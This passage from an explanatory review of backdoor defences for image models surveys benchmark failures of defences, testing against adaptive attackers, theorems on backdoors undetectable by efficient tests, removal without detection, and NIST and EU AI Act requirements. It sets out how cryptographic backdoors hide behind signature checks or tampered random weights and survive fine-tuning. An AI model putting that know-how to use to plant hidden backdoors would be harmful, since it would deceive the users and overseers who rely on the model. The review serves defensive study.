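Results on one dataset did not reliably predict results on another. On ImageNet, Metasift was the only defence that worked well, with an ASR of at most 1% and a clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%, but it had ruined the CIFAR-100 models. NAD did comparatively well on CIFAR-100 but badly damaged accuracy on ImageNet. I-BAU had a similar ASR on all the datasets, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell to almost zero.

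The results also depended on the network. A defence called Trap and Replace cut the ASR on CIFAR-100 to about 7% in DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% in a vision transformer. Three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, detected successful BadNets attacks in different networks but missed Narcissus, an attack whose poisoned images keep their correct labels. When the researchers repeated one experiment ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences. A single run can therefore mislead, so a planted-backdoor test should include several copies of each kind of backdoor.

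The default settings may have caused some of these failures, and Abad and colleagues say that they probably underestimated several defences. A user who downloads a defence faces the same problem, because most papers give no rule for choosing settings on a new model. All three datasets are for classification, so the review gives no direct evidence about segmentation.

### Attackers who know the defence

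Once a defence is published, attackers can test their models against it before releasing them. The first test of a defence usually uses backdoors older than the defence, so it shows how well the defence works against attackers who didn't know about it. DECREE, for example, did very well on the attacks its developers chose but missed a later one by Liu and Zhang.

Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the defences had been tested against an attacker who knows about them, with 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. They write in their introduction that this almost never happens, but their own count contradicts that. However, the count includes even weak tests, and the designers of a defence have little incentive to break it.

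It is better to give the full description of the defence, including its thresholds, to people who gain nothing if it holds, and have them try to plant a backdoor that survives it. The report should state how much time and computing they had. It should also give their result separately from the ordinary tests, because an average would not show how well the defence works against either kind of attacker. If the team fails, a more determined attacker may still succeed.

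### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers with two possible outputs cannot be detected by any efficient test. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The attacker has a secret key that can be used to turn any input into a similar one with the opposite output.

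The black-box theorem applies to a tester who can only send inputs to the model and look at the outputs. It covers every training procedure, and its only assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption, though nobody has proved it.

The proof uses digital signatures. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a signature and departs from normal behaviour only if the signature is valid. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find a triggered input. The backdoored and original models therefore agree on every input the tester can find, and their clean scores are practically the same.

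Trigger inversion fails against this backdoor because access to the weights doesn't help the tester find a trigger. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the weights look normal, and the construction doesn't hide the part that checks signatures. A user who compared the backdoored model's layers with those of the public model might well notice the added part.

Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer, so that ordinary training by gradient descent never changes it. A user would probably notice that training had no effect.

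The white-box theorem is about a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It is a stronger guarantee for the attacker, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved it only for two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. The main one has the form

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

Training adjusts only the wᵢ and leaves the random numbers gᵢ and bᵢ fixed. The attacker runs the honest training procedure on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the tampered numbers from honest ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. For the other kind of network, which uses random ReLU units (these output zero for negative inputs), the proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

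This result has two weaknesses for an attacker. Anyone who sees one triggered input beside its original can work out the trigger for all other inputs. In the lattice-based version, people without the key can also efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the backdoor's, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are. The backdoored and honest models are then so statistically similar that even unlimited computing power would hardly help distinguish them. The backdoor lets its owner find very different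 inputs that get almost the same output, a narrower power than choosing the output.

SAM meets neither set of conditions, since training adjusts all the layers of its encoder. The white-box theorems therefore don't show that someone could hide a backdoor in SAM's weights from every efficient test, though they do mean that nobody can promise a scanner that works for all neural networks. The gap between the theorems and practical models is also narrowing. Bogdanov and colleagues cite a 2026 result, based on sparse PCA, on undetectable backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers.

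All of these constructions need an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison the training labels has less power. Training on poisoned labels is a way of learning the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the attacker's training run can learn that rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. Kaneko found no exception in experiments with four language models.

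The theorem assumes the defender already has examples with and without the trigger, which someone who has just downloaded a model lacks. It becomes useful later, for example when an input filter has collected triggered images or an accident has revealed some. The theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule, so it doesn't guarantee that the defender can discover or remove a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

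The 2022 theorems rule out some kinds of detection but do not rule out removal. One author compared removal to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for certain tasks, backdoors can be removed without first being detected.

They begin with an older example. A program adds numbers modulo n, which means that it keeps only the remainder after division by n, and it gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u and computes

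(x + u) + (y − u)

with the faulty program doing each step. With n = 100, x = 7, y = 5 and u = 30, the program computes 37, then 75 (because −25 and 75 have the same remainder), and then 112, which becomes 12. Each step is right with a probability of 85%, so all three are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the calculation 101 times with different values of u and taking the most common answer is right at least 99% of the time. The user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

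This works because addition has a structure that links the answer for one input to the answers for random other inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore make their assumption about the true answers and none about how the model was built. The model must be accurate on average, but the user can check that with a few labelled examples. They cover three classes of tasks:

| True answers are close to | What the method produces |
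|---|---|
| a Fourier-heavy function, meaning a sum of a few strong patterns in the inputs | a complete new model |
| a linear function | a corrected answer for one input at a time |
| a polynomial | a corrected answer for one input at a time |

Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. For these, the method uses the suspect model only to find which patterns matter, then estimates their strengths from trusted examples. The new model is essentially the same whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor.

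For linear functions, the method queries the model at two random points on a line through the input and extrapolates from their scores. If the scores are 5 and 7 at distances of 1 and 2 from the input, the input's score should be 3. The method chooses the points so that each, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, where a model with good average accuracy is usually right. It then repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the estimates.

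Extending a line also magnifies errors. In the basic theorem, the error can grow by a factor of 20n, where n is the number of input values. An image for SAM has 1,024 × 1,024 × 3 values, so the factor would be about 63 million. A later version in the same paper reduces this growth. The theorem also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over their range, which photographs are not. Nobody has shown that the outline of a tumour is close to a linear function, a simple polynomial or a sum of a few patterns of pixels. The result offers no protection for segmentation models yet, but it is a reason to keep looking for such methods.

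Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already proposed a simpler remedy, averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of the input. If the true answers vary smoothly, this provably neutralises triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does. The 2024 paper points out that an attacker who controls the model can corrupt its answers on the whole neighbourhood of an input, which makes the average wrong as well.

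### What official texts require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in March 2025. It classifies attacks, including backdoor and model poisoning, and describes known countermeasures and their limits. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't set a test that a model must pass.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but the relevant part does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning and model poisoning. The article defines model poisoning as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training", which would cover a downloaded encoder that a company builds into its product. It sets no maximum ASR and requires no particular test.

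A 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, sets the current dates. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, which Annex III of the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to products covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
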